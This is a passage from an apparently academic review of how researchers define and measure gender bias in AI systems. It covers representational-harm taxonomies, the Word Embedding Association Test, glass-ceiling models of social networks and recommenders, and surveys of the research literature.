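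Katzman and colleagues then sorted the existing ways of measuring bias in image tagging into five types and found that each type could detect all four harms. The table gives their examples for stereotyping.

| Method | What the researcher examines | A possible sign of gender stereotyping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidence | Whether a problematic tag or pairing occurs at all | The available tags include "boyish" and "girly" |
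| Distribution | How often each group's pictures receive each tag | Tags for professions go more often to men |
| Performance | How accurate the tags are for each group | The tag "doctor" is more accurate for men |
| Perturbation | Whether the tags change when one feature of the picture changes | Standardised headshots of politicians get different tags depending on gender |
| Internals | What the software relies on | It relied on a truck in the picture when it wrongly tagged someone as a man |

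A researcher who reports a gap in accuracy therefore hasn't yet said which harm the gap is evidence of. Even a perfect score can be a bad sign, because if software appears to tag everyone's gender without error, the labels it is scored against must rest on the assumption behind reification, that gender can be read from a photograph.

Reducing one of these harms can increase another. Deleting all gender tags would stop the software from reifying gender but would guarantee that the suffragists appear as "people". Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might sensibly delete tags that a company describing pictures to blind people would keep.

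### What a sentence does

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) offer more exact definitions for software that produces language. They criticise researchers for using "harm" to mean both what a system writes and what happens as a result. To separate the two, they use the work of the philosopher J. L. Austin, who analysed speaking as a kind of action. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" involves the words themselves (the *locution*), the request made in uttering them (the *illocution*), and the consequences, such as the salt arriving (the *perlocution*).

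Suppose a chatbot writes "Women are naturally caring." The illocution is a stereotyping description of women. The consequences might include a reader who believes it and a woman who feels worse for reading it. Corvi and colleagues call only the consequences harms, and define the three main acts by what they do to a group:

- A *stereotyping* act presents the members of a group as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership. The sentence about caring implies that an uncaring woman isn't quite a proper woman. Flattering and neutral stereotypes count as well as hostile ones.
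- A *demeaning* act sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a test of membership.
- An *erasing* act presents a social hierarchy as simpler or more uniform than it is, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

They divide these acts into about three dozen patterns, each with a fill-in-the-blank sentence. With "women" in the blank, "Women should be gentle" is a stereotyping act, while "Women are all legs!" and "Women are such babies" are demeaning ones. Telling a woman that she shouldn't have dressed that way if she didn't want men to harass her is an erasing act, because it puts some of the blame for a harm on the person who suffered it.

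This is much more specific than "biased language", and two people checking the same chatbot could use it to find exactly where they disagree. But it applies to one sentence at a time, so the translation program that swapped the genders of the nurse and the doctor would pass. Neither of its sentences matches a pattern, and the error is visible only to someone who compares them with the original or looks at many translations. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they look for particular kinds of output rather than differences in distribution or performance.

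Some of the patterns are also open to political dispute. Corvi and colleagues class the statement that people "shouldn't get special treatment just because they're" members of a group as erasing, because it ignores differences in what people need. An opponent of quotas could say the same thing because they sincerely believe in equal treatment. The template makes such sentences easy to find, but people still have to argue about whether they are harmful.

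Corvi and colleagues also hold that a harmful output entrenches a hierarchy at the moment the system produces it, while changes in belief may come then or later. But if a chatbot writes an insult to women into a file that nobody opens, it is hard to see what it has entrenched. One could say that the insult wrongs women without harming them, as a slander that nobody hears might, but it seems that an insult must reach someone to count as a harm.

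### What happens in people's minds

Chien and Danks surveyed definitions of representational harm and found that nearly all referred to observable behaviour, such as stereotyping or abusive language. They consider such behaviour only a symptom of the harm. They also object that researchers often note a resemblance between a system's output and an existing inequality without showing that the output makes the inequality worse.

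Their own definition covers changes in what people believe, notice, want or feel that could eventually harm them. For example, a person may consider fewer options. They cite research in which girls who believed girls were worse at soccer performed worse at soccer tasks, and they note that male nurses face questions about their competence and masculinity. Other changes include stress, fear of confirming a stereotype, and conflict within or between groups.

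Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these states. Chien and Danks analyse a conversation with ChatGPT about soccer in which the first answer associated soccer stars with men. Nobody was refused anything, and the answers were informative. To test whether such a conversation affects a girl who plays soccer, a researcher could give her the four-question Perceived Competence Scale or a 23-question measure of feelings of inadequacy before and after it.

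Chien and Danks acknowledge the difficulties. Users would tire of surveys, and many would not want to reveal their gender to a chatbot company. The questionnaires measure low self-esteem, not the damage that follows from it, which may take years to appear and may have many causes. Effects too small to notice in one person can also matter across a large population. If an answer made each of a million women 0.1 percentage points less likely to apply for a certain kind of job, no individual would notice, but there would be 1,000 fewer applications.

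A psychological definition also has trouble with an example that Chien and Danks discuss. Suppose an image generator has drawn only men when asked for a computer scientist, and its owners change it to draw women and non-binary people too. Some boys may now find it a little harder to picture themselves in the job, and under the definition that could be a harm to them. Chien and Danks accept this, and reply that men were never entitled to an advantage that came from biased historical practices. This is a good reply, but it relies on a claim about what people owe each other, which a questionnaire could not establish. Relational equality could support the claim, because it gives a reason to treat the girls' earlier loss as an injustice and the boys' loss as the end of a privilege.

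### Measuring associations between words

The best-known measurements of gender stereotypes in software date from 2016 and 2017. They concern word embeddings, the lists of numbers behind the programmer and homemaker analogy. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding learned from Google News articles, in which each word had 300 numbers. Those numbers can be treated as an arrow, and the standard measure of how similar two words are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

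cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where the names of occupations fell along the direction from "he" to "she" in a word embedding. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" lay furthest towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" furthest towards "he". American crowd workers agreed that the embedding's associations matched common stereotypes. Counting phrases would have been misleading because writers tend to mention what is unexpected, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse".

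Bias also appeared in the associations between words that don't refer to gender. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the association of both words with women.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words and treat faster pairing as a sign of stronger association. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of reaction times.

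The tester chooses two sets of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B*. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

In the form given in *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020), the test then compares the two sets of targets:

*S* = mean of *s*(*x*) over all *x* in *X* − mean of *s*(*y*) over all *y* in *Y*

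A result near 0 means that the two sets lean towards *A* about equally. In this example with invented cosines, *X* is "executive" and "salary", *Y* is "home" and "family", *A* is "he" and "man", and *B* is "she" and "woman".

| Target word | Mean cosine with "he" and "man" | Mean cosine with "she" and "woman" | Score *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| executive | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| salary | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
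| home | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| family | 0.21 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

The career words average 0.09 and the family words −0.08, so *S* = 0.09 − (−0.08) = 0.17. The career words are closer on average to the male words, and the family words to the female ones.

To judge whether this could be chance, the tester calculates *S* for every way of dividing the target words equally between *X* and *Y*. Four words can be divided into two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the original arrangement gives a result as high as 0.17. A one-in-six chance, about 17%, is too high to rule out luck. With eight words in each set there are 12,870 arrangements, which makes a real pattern much easier to distinguish from chance.

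Researchers also report an effect size, which is *S* divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Here it is 0.17 ÷ 0.104, or about 1.6, which most statisticians would call very large. But the effect size would still be 1.6 if every score in the table were ten times smaller. It measures how cleanly the two sets of words separate, not how far apart they are, so small differences in the scores can produce a large effect size.

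Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people, using a word embedding learned from web pages. Career words were closer to male names, and family words were closer to female names. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) recounts that science words were also closer to "brother", "father" and "grandfather" than to the female equivalents.

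These results are good evidence about the text from which the software learned, but weaker evidence of representational harm. This is because the WEAT is an intrinsic measure, one that tests for bias inside a model's representations, and a woman can encounter the stereotype only when a program turns those numbers into words or a ranking.

The embeddings gave each word one fixed list of numbers. Current language models, which have since replaced them, work out a new list each time a word appears, based on the words around it. These models also write whole answers, so researchers can look for stereotypes in the text users read. Kong's team tried this with models from large South Korean technology companies, asking for stories about an unsolved murder that involved a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Those tests were exploratory and concerned nationality,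 but researchers could run the same test with a woman and a man.

### People whom a count of women and men leaves out

The WEAT formula takes a set of male words and a set of female words. Most measures in this field use the same two categories, so they can't detect some failures.

Suppose a company tests a photo tagger on 490 women, 490 men and 20 non-binary people. The only gender tags are "woman" and "man". The tagger is right about 441 of the women and 441 of the men, which is 90% of each. It is wrong about all 20 non-binary people because it has no correct tag for them. An auditor who compares women with men would find no gap in accuracy, and a more accurate version with the same two tags would still be wrong about those 20.

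Katzman and colleagues class this as erasure. They also describe a separate harm to individuals, who lose the chance to say what gender they are. Adding a "non-binary" tag would fill the gap in the list, but the software would still infer gender from appearance, and a correct inference could expose someone to violence or job loss. The better remedy here may be to stop tagging gender or to ask people their gender.

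Kong gives an example with more immediate consequences. Some airport body scanners require the operator to press a button for "female" or "male" before the scan, and the software compares the traveller's body with what is typical for that choice. A non-binary traveller's body often triggers an alarm whichever button the operator presses, and a search follows. An airport could record the extra searches as an unequal burden, and therefore an allocative harm, only if it first recognised non-binary travellers as a group.

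### Whether such harms are too vague to measure

One objection to this view is that it is too vague. Auditors can count how many women saw an advertisement, but they may never agree on whether a picture demeans anyone. If so, companies can't be expected to fix the problem, and nobody could tell whether they had.

Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that about 16% gave only a vague reason for the work or none, and 32% gave no apparent moral reason. They blame the papers for this vagueness rather than the subject. They want researchers to say what a system does, whom it harms, how, and why that is wrong, because otherwise researchers will measure whatever is convenient.

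Kong answers that a harm can be real and recognisable even if there is no scale for measuring it. Young held that a group is oppressed if it suffers any one of five conditions, such as exploitation or powerlessness. Kong similarly argues that a model causes a representational harm if it stereotypes, demeans, erases or reifies a group. This test can identify a harm, but because its result is only yes or no, a company couldn't use it to tell whether a repair had halved the problem.

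Corvi and colleagues separate disagreements about what stereotyping is from disagreements about whether a particular test detects it. Once researchers have settled on a definition, they can write instructions for annotators and count how often a chatbot's answers match each pattern of stereotyping. Katzman and colleagues add that nobody should expect one method to settle the matter, since each reveals a different aspect of the harm. Researchers should name the harm first and then use several methods.

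Practitioners report that representational harms are difficult to measure. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms Caused by LLM-Based Systems* (2024) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners who measured these harms in products that use large language models. Eleven doubted whether publicly available tests measured what they were meant to, and eleven said the tests weren't specific enough to their own systems. Nine said that measuring representational harms required more and different information than measuring other harms. The sample is small, but the interviews suggest that clearer definitions had not yet produced tests that companies could rely on.

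The objection still overstates the contrast with allocation, because auditors who agree on the count can disagree about who was qualified to see the advertisement. But an allocation usually has a standard unit, such as a showing or a loan, while the meaning of a depiction depends on its context. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) similarly argues that rules such as treating like people alike don't carry over to the depiction of groups, so fairness there may need different methods. The evidence supports the claim that representational harms are harder to measure than allocative ones, but not that they are too vague to measure.

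Two of the practitioners also said they had less business reason to measure representational harms than other kinds. Some reported that colleagues thought a well-trained model was so unlikely to write anything openly demeaning that checking wasn't worth the effort. Checking for insults would also miss harmful omissions, such as a list of great soccer players that includes only men, all of whom deserve their place.

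## The view that the deeper bias lies in how systems arrange people and information

Adding three women to an all-male list of great soccer players improves the list. But whoever writes the next one will still have grown up watching mostly men's matches, and a video site may still suggest another men's match to anyone who has just finished one. On the structural view, these arrangements are the deeper bias because they keep producing lopsided lists after someone has corrected one.

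People who hold this view can agree that unequal advertising and demeaning pictures do harm. But they object that counting jobs or pictures only describes what a system has produced, and doesn't explain why it will keep producing similar results. Philosophers look for the cause in a society's rules and institutions, while network researchers look for it in the links between people.

### Injustice without a culprit

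Iris Marion Young's best-known example, in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Flats near her work cost too much. She finds one further out, but she needs a car to live there, and after paying for the car she can't afford the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance. She may become homeless even though everyone she dealt with followed the law. An auditor could test every landlord in the city for bias against women and find none. Young concludes that people who take part in such a housing market share responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy.

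Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that research on fair algorithms has copied three weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law. One is the search for a culprit. In 1978, the legal scholar Alan Freeman criticized courts for expecting victims to trace their loss to a particular blameworthy person. Researchers who look for "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" blame a component instead of a person, but they still set aside any cause they can't isolate. On the invented job site, an investigator who found no prejudiced programmer and no faulty data would end the investigation, and the site would still suggest mostly women in lower-paid work as contacts for women.

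Another weakness is looking at one characteristic at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw found that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men or with white women, who each had an advantage Black women lacked. Testing software on more combinations of race and gender would reveal more gaps, but Hoffmann argues that it still wouldn't explain how institutions came to rank those groups.

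The remaining weakness is a narrow focus on rights, opportunities and resources. Everyone may have an equal right to enter a building that has steps and no ramp, but a wheelchair user can't exercise it. Hoffmann similarly argues that equal error rates can have unequal effects, because better-off people have more time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 100 women and 100 men, out of equal numbers of creditworthy applicants. If 60 of the men and 30 of the women can afford to appeal, and all of them do so successfully, 40 men and 70 women still have no loan. The software passes a test of equal error rates, but the outcome is unfair because fewer women could afford to appeal.

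Hoffmann also argues that focusing on rights and resources has not worked for the worst-off groups, and cites growing racial wealth gaps in the United States. This is weaker evidence, because the gaps might have grown faster without antidiscrimination law. Hoffmann accepts that rights and resources could be part of a solution.

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green describes this contrast as one between formal and substantive fairness. Formal fairness concerns only the point of decision, where several popular definitions of fairness usually conflict. In the earlier example where half as many women as men were qualified, a system can't equalise both selection rates and true-positive rates unless it also selects unqualified people. Substantive fairness starts from the inequality between the groups, so someone following Green would ask why fewer women were qualified and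 whether changing that would do more good than choosing a better formula.

A formula can even hinder deeper reform. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes the worry that equalising college offers could become an easy substitute for improving schools in poor neighbourhoods, or that a fairer hiring tool could hide a hostile workplace. But it also argues that computing can help people who want deeper reform, because it can diagnose a problem and make everyone state their assumptions exactly. The network research is an attempt at this kind of diagnosis.

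### A glass ceiling from small preferences

A glass ceiling is an unseen barrier that keeps women or minorities out of the top ranks whatever their qualifications. Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015), in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks*, asked whether one could arise just from the way people form contacts. *Homophily* is the tendency to associate with people like oneself. Their model treats a person's number of links as a measure of success, and it grows as follows:

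1. A newcomer joins the network. The newcomer is a woman with probability *r*, which is below one half, and otherwise a man.
2. The newcomer picks an existing member at random, but members with more links are proportionally more likely to be picked.
3. If the two have the same gender, they form a link. If not, they form one with probability *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), and otherwise the newcomer goes back to step 2.

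Avin and colleagues consider doctoral students choosing mentors. Women and men prefer mentors of their own gender equally strongly, and every student finds a mentor, so the preference looks harmless.

Suppose a network starts with seven men and three women who have two links each, so the men hold 14 links and the women 6. Seven men and three women join in every round, and *ρ* is 0.7. For simplicity, newcomers choose only among the people who were there when their round began. A male newcomer gives the women's links 70% of their weight, so he picks a woman with probability 4.2 ÷ (14 + 4.2), or 23%. A female newcomer does the same to the men's links, so she picks a woman with probability 6 ÷ (6 + 9.8), or 38%. On average, 2.75 of the first ten newcomers choose a woman, compared with three if they all ignored gender.

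| | Newcomers who choose a woman | Links held by women | Links held by everyone | Women's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | – | 6.00 | 20 | 30.0% |
| Round 1 | 2.75 | 11.75 | 40 | 29.4% |
| Round 2 | 2.70 | 17.45 | 60 | 29.1% |
| Round 3 | 2.67 | 23.12 | 80 | 28.9% |

The table counts each link twice, once for each person. Women fall behind in links because most new students are men, so a female mentor who misses some of the male students loses more than a male mentor who misses some of the female students. Her lower total then makes the next student less likely to pick her.

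The decline does stop. Avin and colleagues prove that women's share of links settles at a value *α* (alpha) that doesn't depend on the starting network. It is the solution of

2*α* = *r* + *rα* ÷ [*α* + *ρ*(1 − *α*)] + (1 − *r*)*ρα* ÷ [*ρα* + 1 − *α*]

The left side is women's share of the two link-ends that each newcomer adds. The first term on the right stands for the women who join, the second for women who choose women, and the third for men who choose women. With *r* = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.7, *α* is about 27.7%.

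A group with 30% of the people and 27.7% of the links doesn't seem badly off. But links attract more links, so a small difference in growth compounds. A man who joins with one link can expect about 35 by the time the network has grown a thousandfold, and a woman about 24. The model's equations give these shares for a very large network:

| Number of links | Women's share of people with at least that many |
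| --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

As the threshold rises, the share keeps falling towards zero. For large *k*, the number of people with *k* links is roughly proportional to *k* raised to the power −*β* (beta), so a higher *β* means fewer people at the top. Avin and colleagues prove that *β* is above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority. In this example, it is about 3.18 for women and 2.94 for men.

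The ceiling disappears if women and men join in equal numbers, or if nobody has a gender preference. It also disappears if people link only within their own gender, because women then fill every top place in their own network. If newcomers ignore popularity, the model no longer produces what Avin and colleagues call a strong glass ceiling, which they define by averaging the squares of people's link counts.

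They compared the model with data on 434,232 computer scientists, using publication records to infer who had mentored whom over three decades. Women were 21% of the researchers but under 15% of those with two or more links. Links between women and men numbered 101,607, fewer than the about 110,777 expected if people ignored gender. The estimated *β* was higher for women (2.91) than for men (2.58), as the model predicts.

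These figures are consistent with the model but don't show that the mechanism it describes is the main cause. The first big drop comes between students, who have one link, and people who have gone on to mentor someone. Women leaving research after their doctorates would produce the same drop. Avin and colleagues acknowledge this "leaky pipeline" as a rival or additional explanation and say that their model captures only one possible mechanism.

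### When software suggests the contacts

The mentor model doesn't include a recommender system, but social networks suggest "people you may know". In 2018, Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau asked what effect adding such suggestions would have.

They studied two common methods of suggesting contacts. A *random walk* of length two goes from a user to one of her contacts at random, then to one of that person's contacts. The *Adamic–Adar index* scores two people by the contacts they share, giving more weight to shared contacts who have few links. Both tend to favour people who are already popular, since someone with 100 contacts lies at the end of far more two-step routes than someone with five. The routes also follow existing links, and people already tend to link to others of their own gender. Users can apply the same preference again when they decide whether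 to accept a suggestion.

*Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks* (Stoica, 2023) gives the central theorem, which concerns a version of the mentor model in which newcomers sometimes also choose at random. Adding random-walk suggestions to this model raises *β* for the minority and lowers it for the majority, so the minority's share of the top ranks falls faster than it would without them. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) emphasises that the software strengthens a bias the network already has.

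The data came from about 550,000 Instagram users, 54% of them women. According to Martineau (2018), in *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women*, the researchers collected it in 2014, before Instagram began automatically suggesting friends of friends. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women. The researchers then ran both methods on this network and recorded whom each method recommended.

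Women made up 48% of the users with at least ten likes or comments. Among users whom the software would recommend at least ten times, they made up 36% under Adamic–Adar and 30% under the random walk. Among the most recommended users, they made up 26% and 28%, respectively. Martineau's wording is loose, but the percentages appear to be women's share of the users at each level.

Sources disagree about women's share of the most popular accounts in the original network. Martineau reports that women were 54% of the top 0.1%, and NYU Journalism's *How algorithms pick winners and losers* puts the figure at 52%. But Stoica's own slides describe women's representation as steadily worsening among more popular accounts, even before any recommendations. If women did hold half of the top places, the suggestions would have created a ceiling there rather than just lowered an existing one. All the sources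 agree that the suggestions favoured men.

No user saw these suggestions. The study shows whom two simple methods would have recommended on an old network, and the effect on real contacts depends on how often people accept the recommendations. The study also doesn't settle whether men's photos were simply better, as one reader of The Morning Paper suggested. The Morning Paper says the difference in preference remained after the researchers allowed for how much people posted, but that adjustment doesn't account for the quality of the photos.

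### Music recommendations that learn from themselves

Suggested contacts can create a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and the system then learns from that behaviour. Such a loop can stabilise, as women's overall share of links does in the mentor model.

A feedback loop can also spread a gap in attention from one subject to another. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) uses simulated users to explore how this might happen in a professional network. Suppose a woman posts about both her research and her children, and her male colleagues read only the posts about research. Because they often ignore her posts, the feed may start hiding the ones about research too. At a conference, she and these colleagues would have kept talking because of their shared interest in research.

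*Break the Loop* (Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, 2021) studied a feedback loop in music recommendation, starting with interviews with nine musicians, seven of them men. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular styles, but all wanted platforms to promote women's music. One argued for doing this gradually so that listeners wouldn't dislike the change and leave.

The team then tested a widely used form of collaborative filtering on records from Last.fm, a site that logs the music people play. The software learns a list of numbers for each listener and artist from past plays, then recommends the artists whose numbers best match the listener's. In the main dataset, 25.4% of the recommended artists were women, almost exactly their 25.3% share of what people had already played, so an auditor who compared only these shares would find nothing wrong.

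The order of the list was less even. Counting the top place as 0, the first man appeared at position 0.6 on average and the first woman at 6.8. Some of this gap is expected, because the first member of any minority tends to appear later. In random lists, the first woman appeared at 3.3, about half as far down as in the software's lists. Some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between listeners. One listener's list might have five women and another's none, and averaging the two makes women look lower-ranked even if they rank high in the lists that include them.

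Counting can also mislead in the other direction. When the team recommended the same set of most popular tracks to everyone, women's music made up 67% of the recommendations. But those recommendations included only 130 tracks by women, compared with 18,825 under collaborative filtering. Nearly all the exposure went to a few stars, leaving thousands of other women with none.

To simulate the loop, Ferraro and colleagues assumed that every listener played all ten recommended artists, added those plays to the records, retrained the software and repeated this 20 times. They also tried a simple correction that moves every man down the list by a fixed number of places, *λ*. With *λ* = 7, a man ranked first drops to eighth, so a woman ranked seventh passes him.

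| Places each man moves down | Average loss on a standard accuracy score |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 15.0% |

Moving men down seven places raised women's share of recommendations almost two percentage points above their share of original listening, and brought the first woman and the first man to similar positions in the long run. Moving them down 20 places added more than six points. Later rounds needed less correction because the software was learning from the simulated plays and had begun to recommend more women by itself, which a one-time repair to a list could not achieve.

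That result depends heavily on the assumption that people play whatever the system recommends. Real listeners skip songs, and if they skipped those by the added women, the software would learn to stop recommending them. In a later simulation, reported in *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer varied how listeners choose and found that re-ranking affected fairness over time more than the choice model did. This makes the result less dependent on that assumption, but the listeners in both studies were simulated.

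### Whether "structure" explains too much

A sceptic may say that researchers use "structure" as a label for whatever is left over when they fail to find bias anywhere else. Some structure can be found to explain why women have fewer links or why they have more, so the idea doesn't predict which result researchers will find.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, broadens "structural" further to cover any setting in which relationships between people or things are central to the outcome, including social networks, rankings and road maps. A navigation app, for example, could choose a good route for every driver and still deprive a neighbourhood's shops of passing trade. This broad definition helps show what these cases share, but almost anything could count as structural under it. Ferrara's thesis also isn't mainly about gender. Tan and colleagues'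 YouTube experiment (2026) tests more directly how a recommender system separates women's and men's feeds.

The Instagram study seems to support the sceptic. In the mentor model the minority hits the ceiling, but on Instagram women were the majority and the suggestions still favoured men. The researchers explain this by men's stronger preference for their own gender, and Stoica shows that unequal preferences can reverse the usual result. Their explanation could look like an excuse made up afterwards.

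But each preference can be measured, and the model then gives a definite prediction. Extending the mentor model to unequal preferences yields a rough rule. Each gender's share of newcomers is multiplied by the chance that one of them passes over a member of the other gender, and the gender with the larger product gains the advantage. If men are 1.2 times as likely to engage with men, they pass over about 17% of the women they would otherwise have chosen, and 46% × 17% is about 8%. For women the figures are 54% and 9%, which gives about 5%. The rule predicts an advantage for men. If the two preferences were swapped, it would predict an advantage for women, and the Instagram data would count against it. A better test would be to measure the preferences in a new network first and predict the ranking from them.

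Other models make equally definite predictions. *Stronger together?* (2024) finds that a minority whose members link more among themselves becomes less visible overall if it makes up less than 25% of the network. On this account, encouraging women to network with each other could make them less visible in computer science, where the mentor data had 21% women, but not in a field with 35%. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) models people joining groups and finds that a ceiling appears only if people prefer their own kind when they follow popularity. A preference that operates only in random encounters doesn't produce one. If so, a platform could change only the suggestions that depend on popularity.

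One of these predictions already looks doubtful. The mentor model requires *β* to be above 3 for women, but the estimate from computer science was 2.91. Estimates from the team's simulated networks also came out slightly low, so the shortfall may be measurement error. The men's estimate of 2.58 is much further below 3 than the 2.86 in the team's simulation, which suggests that something besides the model's three ingredients helped a few men gain very many students.

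The sceptic has a stronger case against the philosophical version. The phrase "ordinary rules and practices" is broad enough to cover almost any gap between women and men, and Young doesn't estimate how many people in Sandy's position would keep their homes if landlords asked for one month's rent instead of three. She was explaining why such a situation is unjust and who should help to change it, not predicting the effect of a different rule. But anyone who blames structural injustice for a particular gap still has to name the rule and say what would happen without it, as Zhang and Hosoi did for a lender's single threshold.

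## How much research has gone to each kind of harm

Kong argues that research on fair machine learning concentrates on allocation and pays too little attention to how systems depict people. Blodgett and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism of research on language software, where many papers study stereotypes and almost none measure who gets a job or a loan. Both can be right because they describe different fields.

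### Thirty motives and four techniques

To find their 146 papers, Blodgett and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for papers with the keywords "bias" or "fairness" that were available before May 2020. They excluded research on speech and papers that used the keywords in another sense, such as media bias. They then followed citations in both directions to find papers the keywords had missed. They also checked leading machine-learning and web conferences but found no more papers.

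They read each paper and sorted its stated motive separately from the technique it proposed.

| Category | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |
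| Surveys and frameworks | 20 | 20 |

A paper can appear in several rows, so the columns add up to more than 146. About one in five papers gave allocative harm as a reason for the work, but only four papers in the whole survey proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

Most of that gap comes from a habit of argument. In 16% of the papers, or about 23, the researchers named a representational harm together with a more distant allocative one, usually the possibility that stereotypes in the software would affect the screening of résumés. Many of them used this imagined loss to justify the work without measuring it. Since only 30 papers named an allocative motive at all, these 23 or so must make up most of them. It would therefore be a mistake to picture 26 teams trying and failing to measure unfair hiring. Most were studying stereotypes, and hiring gave them a reason that readers would accept.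 (Whether a stereotype score predicts anything about hiring is a separate question.)

Stereotyping shows the reverse pattern. More papers propose techniques to address stereotyping than give it as their motivation, so at least eight must have proposed such a technique without giving stereotyping as a reason.

The survey is good evidence about written-language research up to early 2020, but that field was unusual in that more than a third of the papers dealt with embeddings. An embedding doesn't select applicants, so a researcher who studies one on its own can measure only associations. The counts cover race and other characteristics as well as gender. The category "other representational harm" includes software that works less well for some groups, which Shelby and colleagues later classified as a quality-of-service harm. Moving those papers to their own category would shrink the representational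 total but leave the allocative count at four.

### A wider search reverses the balance

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) counted measures rather than papers. They studied how computing researchers test whether a system meets ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. They searched two large computing archives, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, for papers from January 2017 to August 2023, and added others through citations and expert advice. They kept 257 papers, which contained 791 measures, and sorted the measures by the five kinds of harm that Shelby and Rismani had helped to define in 2023.

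Of the 791 measures, 198 were tied to allocative harm, 104 to representational harm and 53 to quality of service. Allocative measures outnumbered representational ones by almost two to one. The other 436 concerned interpersonal and societal harms, and a large share of these measures dealt with privacy, trust or whether people can understand a system.

Rismani and colleagues' choice of archives probably explains part of the difference from the 2020 survey. They didn't query the ACL Anthology, so much of the language research could enter their review only through citations or experts. Their search also ended too early to include most of the work on current chatbots and image generators. And because they counted measures rather than papers, a paper that compares ten fairness formulas counts ten times as much as one that develops a single careful test of stereotyping.

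More seriously, many measures could belong to several kinds of harm, and in those cases the team followed the framing of the original paper. For example, the review lists one measure from the music study by Ferraro, Serra and Bauer, the share of recommendations that go to each gender, under representational harm. It lists another, the distance between that share and a listener's own history, under quality of service. Anyone who regards exposure as something a platform distributes would put both under allocative harm, which would change the ratio without any change in the research. So the figures of 198 and 104 reflect how researchers describe their measures, which is only a rough guide to what the measures detect.

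Two of the review's other findings depend less on labels. None of the 104 measures of representational harm examined how people interact with a system's output, so none would record the changes in belief or self-regard that Chien and Danks want researchers to look for. Rismani and colleagues also tied 205 measures to societal harm, the category that includes information bubbles in Shelby's scheme, but they found none for cultural, economic or political damage. The main types of measure in that category test whether people understand a system and how much energy it uses. Judging by this corpus, researchers have measured structural harms much less than allocative or representational ones.

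In *A systematic review of socio-technical gender bias in AI algorithms*, Hall and Ellis (2023) searched for research on gender bias that considered people and institutions as well as software. They found 177 articles and selected 64 for close analysis. They report that most previous research had concentrated on technical causes, consequences and solutions. The most common social consequence was the amplification of existing bias, at 28%.

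That category doesn't show how much research went to each kind of harm, because software can amplify a bias by hiding vacancies from women, by drawing every surgeon as a man or by narrowing women's contacts. The 64 articles also can't show how common social research is, since the review included only articles with a social viewpoint. The social remedies proposed most often in the review were more diverse development teams (30%), greater awareness (23%) and keeping a person involved in decisions (23%), all of which concern the people who build or supervise a system.

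### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers published over ten years at four leading venues in language processing, machine learning and fairness. Gender was by far the most common subject, studied in 151 papers, compared with 57 for race or ethnicity. Some researchers explained that gender is easy to study because large datasets already label it. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as binary.

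Definitions had not improved much since Blodgett's survey. Ghosh and Wilson found that 155 of the 189 papers did not define "bias" in words. Sixty-one of these gave examples instead, and 94 relied on a formula or a score. A formula such as the difference between the numbers of women and men in search results doesn't show whether the researcher is worried about lost exposure or a misleading picture, so a reviewer would have to guess which harm to count.

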